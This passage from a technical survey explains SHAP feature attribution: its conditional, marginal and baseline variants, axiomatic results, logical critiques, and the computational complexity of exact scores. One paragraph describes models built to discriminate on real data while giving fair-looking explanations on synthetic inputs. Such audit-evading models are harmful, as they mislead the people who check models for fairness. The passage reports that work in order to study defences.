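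Credit for unused features can also help to detect discrimination. *Null importance* relates several fairness criteria to different meanings of "irrelevant". Demographic parity, for example, requires the prediction to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. Removing sex from a model does not achieve this if sex can be inferred from the other inputs. Marginal SHAP then gives sex a score of zero, which correctly shows that the model does not use sex as an input but is not evidence of demographic parity. Conditional SHAP can give credit to an unused feature. In an example from Chen, Janizek and colleagues, a linear model of five-year mortality does not use body mass index, but conditional SHAP still gives the index credit because it is correlated with inputs such as waist circumference.

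Someone who wants to hide discrimination can exploit the unrealistic inputs that Kernel SHAP generates. Slack and others (cited by Kumar and colleagues) built models that discriminate on real data but behave differently on these inputs, so that the explanations look fair. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested whether conditional SHAP prevents this. They trained a network on census data to predict income with a deliberate dependence on sex, then reversed that dependence in regions with little data. The new network made the same prediction as the original on more than 99% of test points, but the importance of sex fell sharply in baseline and marginal SHAP, and by more than half in their estimates of conditional SHAP. Conditioning divides by the probability of the known values, so when those values are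 rare, even outputs in sparse regions can carry a large weight.

Yeh and colleagues propose to multiply the model's output by the data density p:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_R) × p(x_S, b_R)

They prove that this is the only value function with seven properties that refer to both f and p, one of which limits the influence of regions with little data. The importance of sex hardly changed under this version. However, the scores now sum to f(x)p(x) − f(b)p(b), so they explain the product of output and density rather than the output. In a test on photographs, deleting the highest-scoring pixels reduced this product fastest with the new method, but baseline SHAP was better at finding pixels whose deletion reduced f itself. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) instead decomposes the scores to unify the conditional and marginal versions.

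### Axioms for the model itself

Sundararajan and Najmi solve this by stating the axioms for f from the start. They consider methods that compare x with a single reference input b. For these methods, Shapley's four axioms require that unused features get zero, the scores sum to f(x) − f(b), the scores be linear in the model, and two features with equal roles in f get equal scores if they have equal values in x and equal values in b.

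If features are only ever present or absent, these four determine the scores. With continuous features they do not, because f also has values between b and x, and a method is free to use them. Integrated Gradients, a method for differentiable models, moves from b to x in a straight line and adds up the effect of each feature along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (b + t(x − b)) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

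Baseline SHAP instead switches each feature from b_i to x_i in a single step. Both methods satisfy all four axioms, and so does any weighted average of the two, so infinitely many methods satisfy them.

Baseline SHAP and Integrated Gradients can give different scores, for example for the model (x_1 + x_2)³ at the input (5, 1) with a reference of zeros. The value function of baseline SHAP is 0 for no features, 125 for the first alone, 1 for the second alone and 216 for both. The first feature contributes 125 or 215, depending on the order in which the features are added, so its score is the average, 170. The second contributes 1 or 91, which averages 46. For Integrated Gradients, the slope in either feature at the point (5t, t) is 3(6t)² = 108t², which integrates to 36 over t from 0 to 1. Multiplying by the feature values, 5 and 1, gives scores of 180 and 36.

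| Method | x_1 | x_2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline SHAP | 170 | 46 | 216 |
| Integrated Gradients | 180 | 36 | 216 |

Suppose we divide the change in each feature into small steps and treat each step as a separate player. If f is smooth, the sum of the Shapley values of a feature's steps converges to its Integrated Gradients score as the number of steps grows.

Sundararajan and Najmi need two further axioms to single out one method. Affine scale invariance requires that a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leave the scores unchanged. Demand monotonicity, the third expectation in the table above, requires that raising a feature not lower its score if f never falls as that feature rises. Baseline SHAP is the only method that satisfies these two axioms together with Shapley's four and some technical conditions.

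The proof uses a cost-sharing theorem by Friedman and Moulin. The theorem covers models whose output never decreases when a feature increases, with a reference of zero and an input x that has no negative entries. Scale invariance lets us shift each feature so that its reference value is zero, and flip its sign if its value in x is then negative. Suppose the slopes of the resulting model g are never below −3. Adding 3 times the sum of all the features to g gives a model that never decreases, so g is the difference between that model and 3 times the sum, which also never decreases. The theorem determines the scores for both models, and by linearity the scores for g are their difference.

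The printed corollary for baseline SHAP omits the requirement that the scores sum to f(x) − f(b), although the borrowed theorem includes it. This requirement is necessary because the scores would still satisfy all the other axioms if every one were doubled.

Replacing demand monotonicity with proportionality leads to Integrated Gradients. Proportionality requires scores to be proportional to the input values when the model depends only on the sum of its inputs and the reference is zero. The scores 180 and 36 satisfy this axiom because they are in the ratio 5 to 1, as are the inputs, while 170 and 46 do not.

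Integrated Gradients in turn violates demand monotonicity. The model x_1x_2/(x_1 + x_2), defined as 0 at the reference point (0, 0), never decreases when either input increases. But when the input changes from (1, 1) to (3, 1), the first feature's attribution under Integrated Gradients falls from 0.25 to 0.1875. Under Baseline SHAP, it rises from 0.25 to 0.375.

Which axiom is preferable depends on the application. Proportionality suits inputs that one can add together, such as quantities of the same good. For images with a black reference, Integrated Gradients evaluates the model only on dimmed copies of the image, while baseline SHAP evaluates it on copies with some pixels blacked out, which look less natural. Integrated Gradients doesn't work for decision trees because their outputs change in jumps and have no useful gradient.

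The theorem takes the reference input as given, so the analyst has to choose it. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this flexibility useful. For example, to explain a refused loan, the analyst can pick a reference of the same age as the applicant. Age then gets no credit, and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change.

### Objections that better axioms do not remove

Kumar and colleagues also describe problems that occur even when the features are independent and the versions agree. If a model multiplies inputs that each have mean zero, its average output is zero unless every input is known, so all the features get the same score whatever their values. For the input (10, 1, 0.1), the output is 1 and each feature gets 1/3. Symmetry and efficiency alone force this equal split because the features are interchangeable in v, so giving up the additivity axiom, which Kumar and colleagues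 blame, would not help here.

A second example concerns people who want to know how to improve their result. Let the model be 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, and a person with x = 1 has the highest possible output, 2. Because x is the only feature, its score is the difference between these outputs, 2. Any change in x would lower this person's output, so a positive score for an above-average x does not mean that a higher x would be better. The score compares the output with an average and contains no information about the slope at x.

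Kumar and colleagues also cite two studies of users. In one, many data scientists had an inaccurate idea of what SHAP values represent but still relied on them to judge whether a model was ready for use. The other found no evidence that SHAP helped people tell correct predictions from wrong ones. In their reply, Chen, Janizek and colleagues answer the complaint that neither conditional nor marginal SHAP is right in general, but they do not address these other objections.

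### Exact scores that mislead

Joao Marques-Silva and co-workers make a more radical criticism, judging scores by a logical standard. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their values in x guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise. For a numerical output, "the same prediction" means an output within some tolerance δ of f(x).

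Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, construct a regression model with two continuous features, independent and uniformly distributed between −1/2 and 3/2:

- if x_1 is at least 1/2, the output is x_1;
- if x_1 and x_2 are both below 1/2, it is x_2 − 2;
- if only x_1 is below 1/2, it is x_2 + 1.

For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Fixing x_1 at 1 guarantees this output whatever the value of x_2, so x_1 is relevant and x_2 is irrelevant. The average output is 1/2 with nothing known, 1 with x_1 known, 3/2 with x_2 known and 1 with both known. x_1 therefore contributes 1/2 if it is added first and −1/2 if it is added second, which average to a score of 0. x_2 contributes 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so its score is 1/2 and the irrelevant feature gets all the credit.

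Sampling error and violated axioms do not explain this pattern, because these are exact Shapley values. The choice between conditional and marginal SHAP does not explain it either, because the features are independent. Létoffé and colleagues obtain the same pattern with continuous models and argue that it also occurs with models that can be differentiated any number of times. For every number of features from four up, they construct Boolean classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score.

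Baseline SHAP can fail in the same way. If a model outputs 1 when x_1 is 1 and 2x_2 otherwise, then for the input (1, 1) and a reference of zeros, the value function is 0 for the empty set, 1 for the first feature alone, 2 for the second alone and 1 for both together. The scores are again 0 for the first feature and 1 for the second.

Whether such scores are misleading depends on what the reader takes them to measure. Shapley's axioms do not refer to sufficient sets, and the second feature shifts the average output by 1 when it comes first in the ordering. But a user could naturally read a zero as "this feature did not matter", which would be badly wrong for x_1. The constructions prove that such cases exist but give little evidence of how common they are in trained models. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) reports that they are rather frequent among Boolean classifiers. It also cites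 experiments that found little or no correlation between exact scores and the output of the SHAP software, which would make it hard to infer errors in the software's results from errors in the exact scores.

The critics have since narrowed their claim. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), which NeurIPS rejected after public review, presented the failures as a refutation of the whole approach. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva instead attribute the failures entirely to the value function and keep the Shapley formula.

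### A value function based on sufficiency

Their replacement ignores the size of the output and records only whether the known features guarantee the prediction:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

In the regression example, v is 1 for every coalition that contains x_1 and 0 for the others, so the Shapley formula gives x_1 a score of 1 and x_2 a score of 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that under this value function a feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Contributions cannot cancel because adding a feature to a coalition never lowers v.

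The scores are never negative, and they sum to 1 unless the prediction is the same for every input. They therefore no longer show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, or by how much. They satisfy efficiency for the new v, but generally not local accuracy for f. For regression models, they also depend on the tolerance δ.

A milder alternative sets v(S) to the probability that the prediction stays the same when the features in S are fixed. The existing SHAP package can compute these scores if the model is replaced with a function that outputs 1 when the prediction matches and 0 otherwise. Létoffé and colleagues tried this on six small decision trees, with 112 possible inputs in all. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the inputs, and the modified version did so for none. The trees came from earlier work on SHAP's failures, so these counts do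 not estimate how often SHAP fails in general. The modified version is also not guaranteed to avoid misleading scores, because it turns every model into a Boolean classifier, and exact SHAP scores can mislead for those too.

The scores with the guarantee are harder to compute, because checking that a prediction holds for every value of the unknown features is harder than averaging over those values. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the redefined scores is NP-hard (no polynomial-time method is known) even for a class of Boolean circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores can be computed exactly in polynomial time. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025), by the same three researchers, describes a method for estimating the redefined scores that they consider efficient in practice.

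## The cost of exact computation when features take finitely many values

The Shapley formula sums over coalitions, and in conditional and marginal SHAP each v(S) is itself an average over the missing features. With M features that are each 0 or 1, there are 2^M coalitions, and a coalition S leaves 2^(M − |S|) ways to fill in the missing features. Computing everything directly means adding up 3^M model outputs, or about 3.5 billion for 20 features. Baseline SHAP doesn't average over the missing features, so it runs the model once per coalition, about a million times for 20 features. Marginal SHAP with a background sample of 100 data points needs 100 runs per coalition, or about 100 million in total.

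In conditional SHAP, computing v(S) for a coalition S also involves a statistical problem, because the distribution of the missing features given the known ones is usually unknown. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* studies ways to estimate v(S). It separates this problem from the difficulty of having too many coalitions by using only data sets with few enough features to go through them all.

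### Exact scores without visiting every coalition

Some models allow exact SHAP values to be computed without summing over all coalitions. In a linear model with independent features, adding feature i to any coalition changes its value by β_i(x_i − μ_i), where β_i is the feature's coefficient and μ_i is its mean, so this product is the feature's SHAP value.

Morales (2025), in *SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations*, gives a formula for the SHAP values of any model whose features are independent and take finitely many values. Any such model can be written as a constant plus a sum of products, where each factor in a product depends on a different feature and averages zero. A product of d factors contributes to v(S) only if S contains all d of its features, so each of those features receives 1/d of the product's value at x, as in a unanimity game.

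For example, suppose a model has 40 independent features, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and outputs 3x_1 + 2x_1x_2 − 6x_2x_3x_4. At the input with all features equal to 1, feature 1 gets 3 + 1 = 4, feature 2 gets 1 − 2 = −1, and features 3 and 4 get −2 each. These add up to −1, which is the output, −1, minus the average output, 0. The calculation uses only the model's three terms, even though there are about a trillion coalitions.

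A general model can have as many terms as there are possible inputs, so the formula saves work only if most terms are zero or small enough to drop. Morales proves that dropping terms changes a score by at most a constant times the root-mean-square difference between the full and shortened models.

Different coalitions can also have the same value. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) uses a value function based on interventions in a causal graph, and groups together coalitions that must have the same value. The running time is then proportional to the number of groups, which can be far below 2^M.

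### From average outputs to Shapley values

In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) determined exactly when such savings are possible for independent features with finitely many values. They proved that a class of models has a polynomial-time algorithm for SHAP scores if and only if it has one for the average output E[f(X)]. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The algorithm for the average output must work for any probabilities of the individual feature values, not just those in the data.

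One direction is local accuracy rearranged:

E[f(X)] = f(x) − (φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_M)

Anyone who can compute the scores can get the average by running the model once and subtracting.

The converse is more surprising, because E[f(X)] is a single number while a Shapley value depends on 2^(M−1) coalitions. Suppose every feature is 0 or 1 and x is all ones. The Shapley weights depend only on coalition size, so we need only the total of the marginal contributions for each size.

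To score feature i, fix it at 1 and then at 0. This gives two models, f_1 and f_0, of the other n = M − 1 features. If feature i is 1 with probability p_i, its marginal contribution to S is

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = (1 − p_i) × ( E[f_1 | S known] − E[f_0 | S known] )

For either model G, let V_k be the sum of E[G | S known] over all coalitions S of size k. We need V_0, …, V_n for both models.

Now choose a number z > 0 and toss a biased coin for each of the n features. With probability z/(1 + z), the feature takes its known value, 1. Otherwise, we draw it from its own distribution. The features that take their known values form a random coalition, and each coalition of size k comes up with probability z^k/(1 + z)^n. But we can also ignore the coins and just look at the resulting inputs. Feature j is then 1 with probability (p_j + z)/(1 + z), independently of the others. Both descriptions must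 give the same average output, so

V_0 + V_1z + V_2z² + … + V_nz^n = (1 + z)^n × E_z[G]

where E_z is the average under the changed probabilities. Van den Broeck and colleagues derive this identity by algebra instead of coin tosses. Its right side needs only one average output. Repeating the calculation for n + 1 different values of z gives n + 1 linear equations for the n + 1 unknown totals. They have exactly one solution, because n + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree n.

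Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least two of its three features are 1. Each feature is 1 with probability 1/2, and the input to explain is (1, 1, 1). Fixing feature 1 at 1 gives f_1, which outputs 1 if at least one of the other two features is 1. Fixing it at 0 gives f_0, which outputs 1 only if both are.

| z | Probability that a feature is 1 | (1 + z)² E_z[f_1] | (1 + z)² E_z[f_0] |
|---|---|---|---|
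| 1 | 3/4 | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 8.75 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 15.75 | 12.25 |

Solving the equations gives V_0 = 0.75, V_1 = 2 and V_2 = 1 for f_1, and 0.25, 1 and 1 for f_0. Multiplying the differences by 1 − p_1 = 1/2 gives total contributions of 0.25, 0.5 and 0 for coalitions of size 0, 1 and 2. With weights of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, feature 1 gets 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. The other two features also get 1/6 each, so the scores add up to 1/2, which is the output (1) minus the average output (1/2).

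Listing the coalitions would be quicker for three features, but for 40 features the method requires 80 average outputs per feature instead of a sum over 550 billion coalitions.

When a feature has more than two values, we first merge all the values that differ from x_j into a single value, "different from x_j", and average the model's output over them. This leaves every v(S) unchanged, so the scores stay the same.

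*The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (2026) uses a similar method for rankings. Given an algorithm for the SHAP scores of a ranking's parameters, it applies an interpolation algorithm by Gilad and colleagues to compute the Shapley values of the ranking's columns.

### Easy and hard models with independent features

The theorem reduces a problem about coalitions to a simpler one about averages. For a linear regression, the average output is the output at the feature means. In a decision tree, each input reaches exactly one leaf, so the average output is the sum of the leaf values, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. When features are independent, this probability is a product with one factor for each feature on the path. If an ensemble adds or averages its trees' outputs, we can compute each tree's average separately. We can therefore compute SHAP scores in polynomial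 time for all these models, and also for factorization machines, which add products of features to a linear regression.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, give a more direct algorithm that doesn't repeatedly call a routine for averages. It works for a family of Boolean circuits that includes decision trees with yes-or-no outputs. In these circuits, the inputs to an AND gate share no features, so their probabilities multiply, and the inputs to an OR gate are never true at the same time, so their probabilities add. If either property is missing, computing SHAP scores becomes #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of a hard search problem.

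Computing SHAP values is also #P-hard for logistic regression, even though the model only applies the logistic function to the output of a linear model. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove this using number partitioning, the problem of counting the ways to split a list of whole numbers k_1, …, k_n into two groups with the same sum, c. They build a logistic regression with weights mk_i and intercept −m/2 − mc, where m is large. An input of zeros and ones selects some of the numbers, and the output is close to 1 if the selected numbers sum to more than c and close to 0 otherwise.

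For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, c is 3. Three of the eight possible selections sum to more than 3, so the average output is very close to 3/8. If we pair each selection with the numbers it leaves out, exactly one of the two sums is above c, unless both equal c. The number of selections that sum to exactly c is therefore 8 − 2 × 8 × 3/8 = 2, namely {3} and {1, 2}. A fast way to average logistic regressions would solve this counting problem for any list, and by the theorem, a fast way to compute their SHAP scores would too. Computing SHAP scores for neural networks with sigmoid units is at least as hard, because a single such unit is a logistic regression.

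The problem is no longer hard if we explain the log-odds of a logistic regression instead of the probability, because the log-odds are linear in the features. The difficulty also depends on the precision of the weights, since number partitioning is hard only when the numbers are very large. If 100 binary features have whole-number weights from 0 to 10, their weighted sum has at most 1,001 possible values. We can add the features one at a time, updating the probability of each possible sum, and then average the logistic function over the final sums, weighted by their probabilities.

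In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) study classifiers that add up one function per feature and compare the sum with a threshold. They prove that computing exact SHAP scores for these classifiers is #P-complete in general, but takes polynomial time if the weights are coarse enough and each feature has a small, fixed set of values. Without the threshold, the scores are easy to compute even with precise weights, because each feature can be handled separately.

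A finite set of values can still be too large to list. A 32-bit integer can take more than four billion values, and Bassan and colleagues treat such features as a separate case. If the function for each feature is a spline, made of a few polynomial pieces, a formula gives its average and regression scores remain easy to compute. Computing even the regression scores is #P-complete if each function is a neural network.

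The equivalence between scores and averages holds for exact values but not for approximations. Arenas and colleagues study formulas that join several AND clauses with OR. A randomised algorithm can quickly estimate the average output of such a formula to within, say, 1% of its true value. Under widely believed conjectures, no such algorithm exists for its SHAP scores, and no algorithm can always determine in polynomial time which of two features has the higher score. This is plausible because a score is built from differences between averages, and the difference between two numbers known to within 1% can be almost entirely error. Sampling can still estimate a score to within a fixed absolute error, which is a much weaker guarantee for scores near zero.

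### Dependent features

The coin tosses no longer work when the features are dependent, because learning the values of some features changes the distribution of the others. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that conditional SHAP is then hard to compute even for extremely simple models.

Suppose the features follow a naive Bayes distribution in which X_0 records whether a patient has a disease, and n symptoms are independent of each other once we know X_0. The model returns X_0 and ignores the symptoms. For a patient with the disease and all the symptoms, marginal SHAP gives X_0 a score of 1 − Pr(X_0 = 1) and each symptom a score of 0. Conditional SHAP also gives credit to the unused symptoms, and deciding whether its score for X_0 exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard.

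Each v(S) is easy to compute in this case, so the difficulty comes entirely from the number of coalitions. By Bayes' rule, the probability of disease given the symptoms in S is a logistic function of a sum with one term per symptom. If the terms are the weights from the number-partitioning problem, v(S) is close to 1 when the numbers in S sum to more than c, and close to 0 otherwise. The score of X_0 is 1 minus a weighted average of these values over all sets of symptoms. The score is about 7/12 for the numbers 1, 2 and 3, which can be split equally, and about 1/2 for 1, 1 and 4, which cannot. Comparing the score with a suitable threshold therefore shows whether an equal split exists.

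With logistic regression and independent features, computing even the base value is #P-hard, so the average inside v(S) is already intractable. In the naive Bayes example, the averages are easy to compute, but computing exact SHAP values is still hard. A simpler model would not help there, because the model in that example only returns one of its inputs.

Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026), in *Beyond Shapley*, show that dropping symmetry can make exact computation tractable. They use asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If the disease causes the symptoms, it always enters first and gets 1 − Pr(X_0 = 1), as in marginal SHAP. The symptoms enter when the disease is already known, and are then independent of each other. Companeetz and colleagues prove that, under naive Bayes, these values can be computed in polynomial time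 for exactly those classes of models whose ordinary SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time with independent features. The result assumes that the arrows in the naive Bayes network are causal, which a good statistical fit does not establish.

Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that exact conditional SHAP is also #P-hard under the empirical distribution, which gives each row of a data set equal probability. This is again true even for models that return a single feature. Individual expectations are still easy to compute. A data set with 1,000 rows has at most 1,000 distinct inputs, however many features there are, so one pass through the rows gives E[f(X)] for any model that is quick to run. Another pass gives any single v(S), by averaging over the rows that match x on S. The hardness result does not contradict the earlier theorem, which applies only to independent features.

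The proof links the scores to a logical formula with one clause for each row i and feature j where the row differs from x. The clause means "row i is excluded or feature j is unknown". Each assignment that satisfies every clause corresponds to a coalition and a set of rows that match x on that coalition. Counting these assignments is #P-hard.

If no row in the data set matches x on the features in S, Van den Broeck and colleagues set v(S) to 0. An input outside the data set then has v(all features) = 0 instead of f(x), which breaks local accuracy. Their hardness result also covers the conditional scores that the first version of TreeSHAP was meant to compute, because a small tree can represent any data set of binary features.

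### Conditional, marginal and baseline SHAP

Most hardness results before 2025 concerned conditional SHAP. Marzouk and colleagues compared conditional, marginal and baseline SHAP and found large differences in complexity. Marginal and baseline SHAP take polynomial time for decision trees, linear regression and ensembles that sum their trees' outputs, even when the features are dependent.

This holds for a data set because marginal SHAP is the average of baseline SHAP over the rows, so it takes one baseline calculation per row, with that row as the reference. In each calculation, a coin is tossed for every feature, and the feature takes its value from x with probability z/(1 + z) and from the reference otherwise. The features of these mixed inputs are independent, so the same equations give the scores from average outputs. The method works even if features are dependent in the data set, because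 each calculation uses only x and a single row.

Marzouk and colleagues extend this to hidden Markov models, which generate the features one after another from a changing hidden state. These models can describe dependence that goes beyond the rows of a data set, and conditional SHAP is #P-hard for them. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) prove that marginal scores for the same trees, ensembles and linear models can also be computed in parallel, in time that grows only like a power of the logarithm of the problem's size if there are enough processors.

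In the table, "hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

| Model | Any version, independent features | Baseline or marginal, data set | Conditional, data set or naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision tree, sum of trees | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard |
| Trees that vote on a class | Hard | Hard | Hard |
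| Logistic regression, sigmoid network | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Binarized network of fixed width | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard |

Tree ensembles appear in two rows because the cost depends on how the ensemble combines its trees' outputs. Marzouk and colleagues prove that baseline SHAP is NP-hard for a forest that outputs the majority vote, by reduction from the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all m clauses in a list. For each clause, they build a tree that votes 1 if the clause is true and an extra feature is switched on. They add m − 1 trees that always vote 0, so the forest outputs 1 only if every clause is true and the extra feature is on. With an input of ones and a reference of zeros, the coalitions cover every possible assignment. Switching on the extra feature never lowers the forest's output, so its SHAP value is positive exactly when some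 assignment satisfies all the clauses.

Each v(S) in this proof takes one run of the forest, so all the difficulty again comes from the coalitions. Anyone who needs exact scores for a forest is therefore better off explaining the average of the trees' outputs than the winning class. For a boosted classifier, explaining the sum of the trees' outputs before the logistic function has the same advantage.

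The last row of the table comes from *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* and concerns networks whose weights and unit outputs are all 1 or −1. The problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, so limiting depth does not help. Limiting width helps because the running time contains a factor of R^W, where W is the width and R is the largest number of active inputs any unit needs to switch on. With R = 10, this factor is 1,000 for a width of 3 and 10^50 for a width of 50. Conditional SHAP stays hard even for very narrow networks, because such a network can return a single feature.

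### What hardness says about a particular model

A hardness result rules out an algorithm that is fast for every model in a class, with no limit on model size, unless widely held beliefs about computation are wrong. A logistic regression with 15 features has 32,768 coalitions, and a computer can go through them all. Larger models may have structure that the proofs do not account for, such as coarse weights or features that rarely interact.

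In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) tested the limits of exact computation for neural networks. Their algorithm groups coalitions by which features they must include and which they must exclude, then computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on v for each group. If a group's bounds differ, the algorithm splits the group on another feature. The total Shapley weight of a group has a simple formula, so the bounds on v give bounds on the scores. For a linear model, the first bounds are exact.

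The algorithm found the exact baseline SHAP values in 34 seconds for a network that recognises handwritten digits, with each image cut into an 8-by-8 grid and an all-zero reference. This was possible despite the 2^64 coalitions, more than 10^19, because the value function v was constant over very large groups of them.

Marginal SHAP on ordinary tables was harder to compute. With a background sample of 100 rows, the standard method, which lists every coalition, ran out of memory beyond 2^20 coalitions. The new algorithm gave exact scores for up to 2^25 coalitions, taking a median of 316 seconds for the largest case. On the Sonar data set, which has 2^60 coalitions, it did not reach exact scores within its ten-minute limit, but it bounded every score to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds.

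The number of coalitions predicted the running time poorly. Reaching the same 10% precision took 127 seconds on the Default data set, which has at most 2^25 coalitions. The type of network also mattered. On a mushroom data set, exact scores took 25 seconds for a piecewise-linear network and 670 seconds for one that used tanh. On three other data sets, all with fewer than 60 features, the algorithm could not find tight bounds.

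## What changes when a feature is continuous

A continuous feature, such as a temperature, can take any value in a range. This adds no coalitions, because M features have 2^M coalitions whatever their values are. The change is in the average inside each v(S). Létoffé and colleagues write this average as a sum if the features have finitely many values and as an integral if they are real-valued. For marginal SHAP,

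v(S) = ∫ f(x_S, z) p_R(z) dz

where R is the set of missing features, z runs over all their possible values, and p_R is their joint density.

SHAP values can sometimes be computed exactly for continuous features, even though no computer can add up infinitely many outputs one at a time. Many integrals have exact solutions, and some versions of SHAP contain no integral.

Take the model f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2, with independent features that are uniform between 0 and 1, and explain the input (0.8, 0.6). Each feature averages 1/2, and the average of a product of independent features is the product of their averages. The four values are therefore

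- v(∅) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- v({1}) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4
- v({2}) = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3
- v({1, 2}) = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

The first feature contributes 0.15 if it is added first and 0.18 if it is added second, so its attribution is the average, 0.165. The second feature contributes 0.05 or 0.08, which averages to 0.065. The two attributions and the base value of 0.25 add up to the output, 0.48. These attributions are exact, and they are both the marginal and the conditional SHAP values because the features are independent.

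Létoffé and colleagues used a regression model to show that exact scores can mislead. That model also has two continuous features, and its scores of 0 and 1/2 come from solving the integrals in the same way.

### A fixed reference or a background sample

Baseline SHAP requires no integration, so running the model 2^M times gives exact scores, apart from rounding. This is true whether a feature has two possible values or infinitely many.

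Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, computed exact SHAP scores for a neural network whose inputs are graphs with 11 nodes. The players are the nodes, each described by continuous features, and a missing node gets the average features of the graph's nodes. For each of 11 test graphs, they ran the network on all 2,048 coalitions. They then used the exact scores to check a faster approximation, which needed only 115 runs per graph. Its scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.994 with the exact ones (1 means that the two lists of scores are proportional). In a second version, they deleted missing nodes from the graph instead and again computed exact scores from 2,048 coalitions.

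Marginal SHAP with a background sample also takes a finite number of model runs, one for each coalition and background row. Whether the result is exact depends on what the sample represents. Chen and colleagues describe several ways to fill in missing features from a finite data set. The table shows the results for x_1x_2 at (0.8, 0.6), with the three rows (0.2, 0.9), (0.5, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.3) as the data.

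| Source of the missing values | Inputs averaged for v(∅) | Base value | x_1 gets | x_2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The single reference (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.165 | 0.065 |
| The three rows | 3 | 0.217 | 0.185 | 0.078 |
| Each feature separately from the three rows | 9 | 0.284 | 0.151 | 0.044 |
| Uniform over each column's range | Infinitely many | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Infinitely many | 0.25 | 0.165 | 0.065 |

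The scores in every row are exact for that row's definition of "missing". If an analyst wants to compare the input with these three data rows, 0.185 is the exact score of x_1. If the data rows are a sample from a population that is uniform between 0 and 1, then 0.185 is an estimate of the population score, 0.165, and the error of 0.02 comes from the sample, not the Shapley formula. Checking local accuracy does not detect this error, because the scores in each row add up to 0.48 minus that row's base value.

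The reference (0.5, 0.5) gives the same scores as the uniform distribution because x_1x_2 is linear in each feature when the other is fixed. For such models, inserting the means of independent features gives the same result as averaging over them. The results differ for x_1²x_2, which is 1/8 at the means but averages 1/6 over the uniform distribution.

### When the integral has a formula

If the analyst knows the model's formula and the distribution of the features, the integral may be easy to solve. For a linear model, the score β_i(x_i − μ_i) depends on the distribution only through each feature's mean, μ_i, so the formula is the same for continuous and discrete features.

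The same reasoning covers additive models, which have a separate and possibly curved function for each feature: f(x) = β_0 + β_1f_1(x_1) + … + β_Mf_M(x_M). With independent features, adding feature i to any coalition changes v by the same amount, so its attribution is

φ_i = β_i ( f_i(x_i) − E[f_i(X_i)] )

The integral over all the missing features reduces to one integral over a single feature. Bassan and colleagues prove that these scores can be computed in polynomial time whenever the one-dimensional integrals can, which is the case for cubic splines and common distributions. For example, if f_i(x_i) = x_i², with x_i uniform between 0 and 1, the average of f_i is 1/3, and at x_i = 0.8 the attribution is 0.64β_i − β_i/3, or about 0.307β_i. Their printed formula mistakenly divides by the number of features as well. The Shapley weights already sum to 1, so with the extra division the scores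 would not satisfy local accuracy.

A decision tree checks only whether a feature is above or below certain thresholds. If it tests a feature at k thresholds, all values within the same interval are equivalent, so the feature behaves as if it had k + 1 values. Suppose a tree tests x_1 at 0.7 and x_2 at 0.5, with both features again uniform between 0 and 1:

| Leaf | Condition | Output | Probability |
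|---|---|---|---|
| A | x_1 above 0.7, x_2 above 0.5 | 10 | 0.15 |
| B | x_1 above 0.7, x_2 at most 0.5 | 4 | 0.15 |
| C | x_1 at most 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

The base value is 0.15 × 10 + 0.15 × 4 = 2.1. For the input (0.8, 0.6), v is 7 with only x_1 known, 3 with only x_2 known and 10 with both known, so the SHAP values are 5.95 for x_1 and 1.95 for x_2. The integrals reduce to probabilities of intervals, so the fast tree algorithms from the previous section also work here when features are independent. In conditional SHAP with dependent features, grouping values into intervals may not be enough, because the exact value of x_1 can carry information about x_2.

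*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) shows that the scores are linear in the leaf values when the tree's structure is fixed. If the leaves in the example output w_A, w_B and w_C, then

φ_1 = 0.525w_A + 0.175w_B − 0.7w_C

φ_2 = 0.325w_A − 0.325w_B

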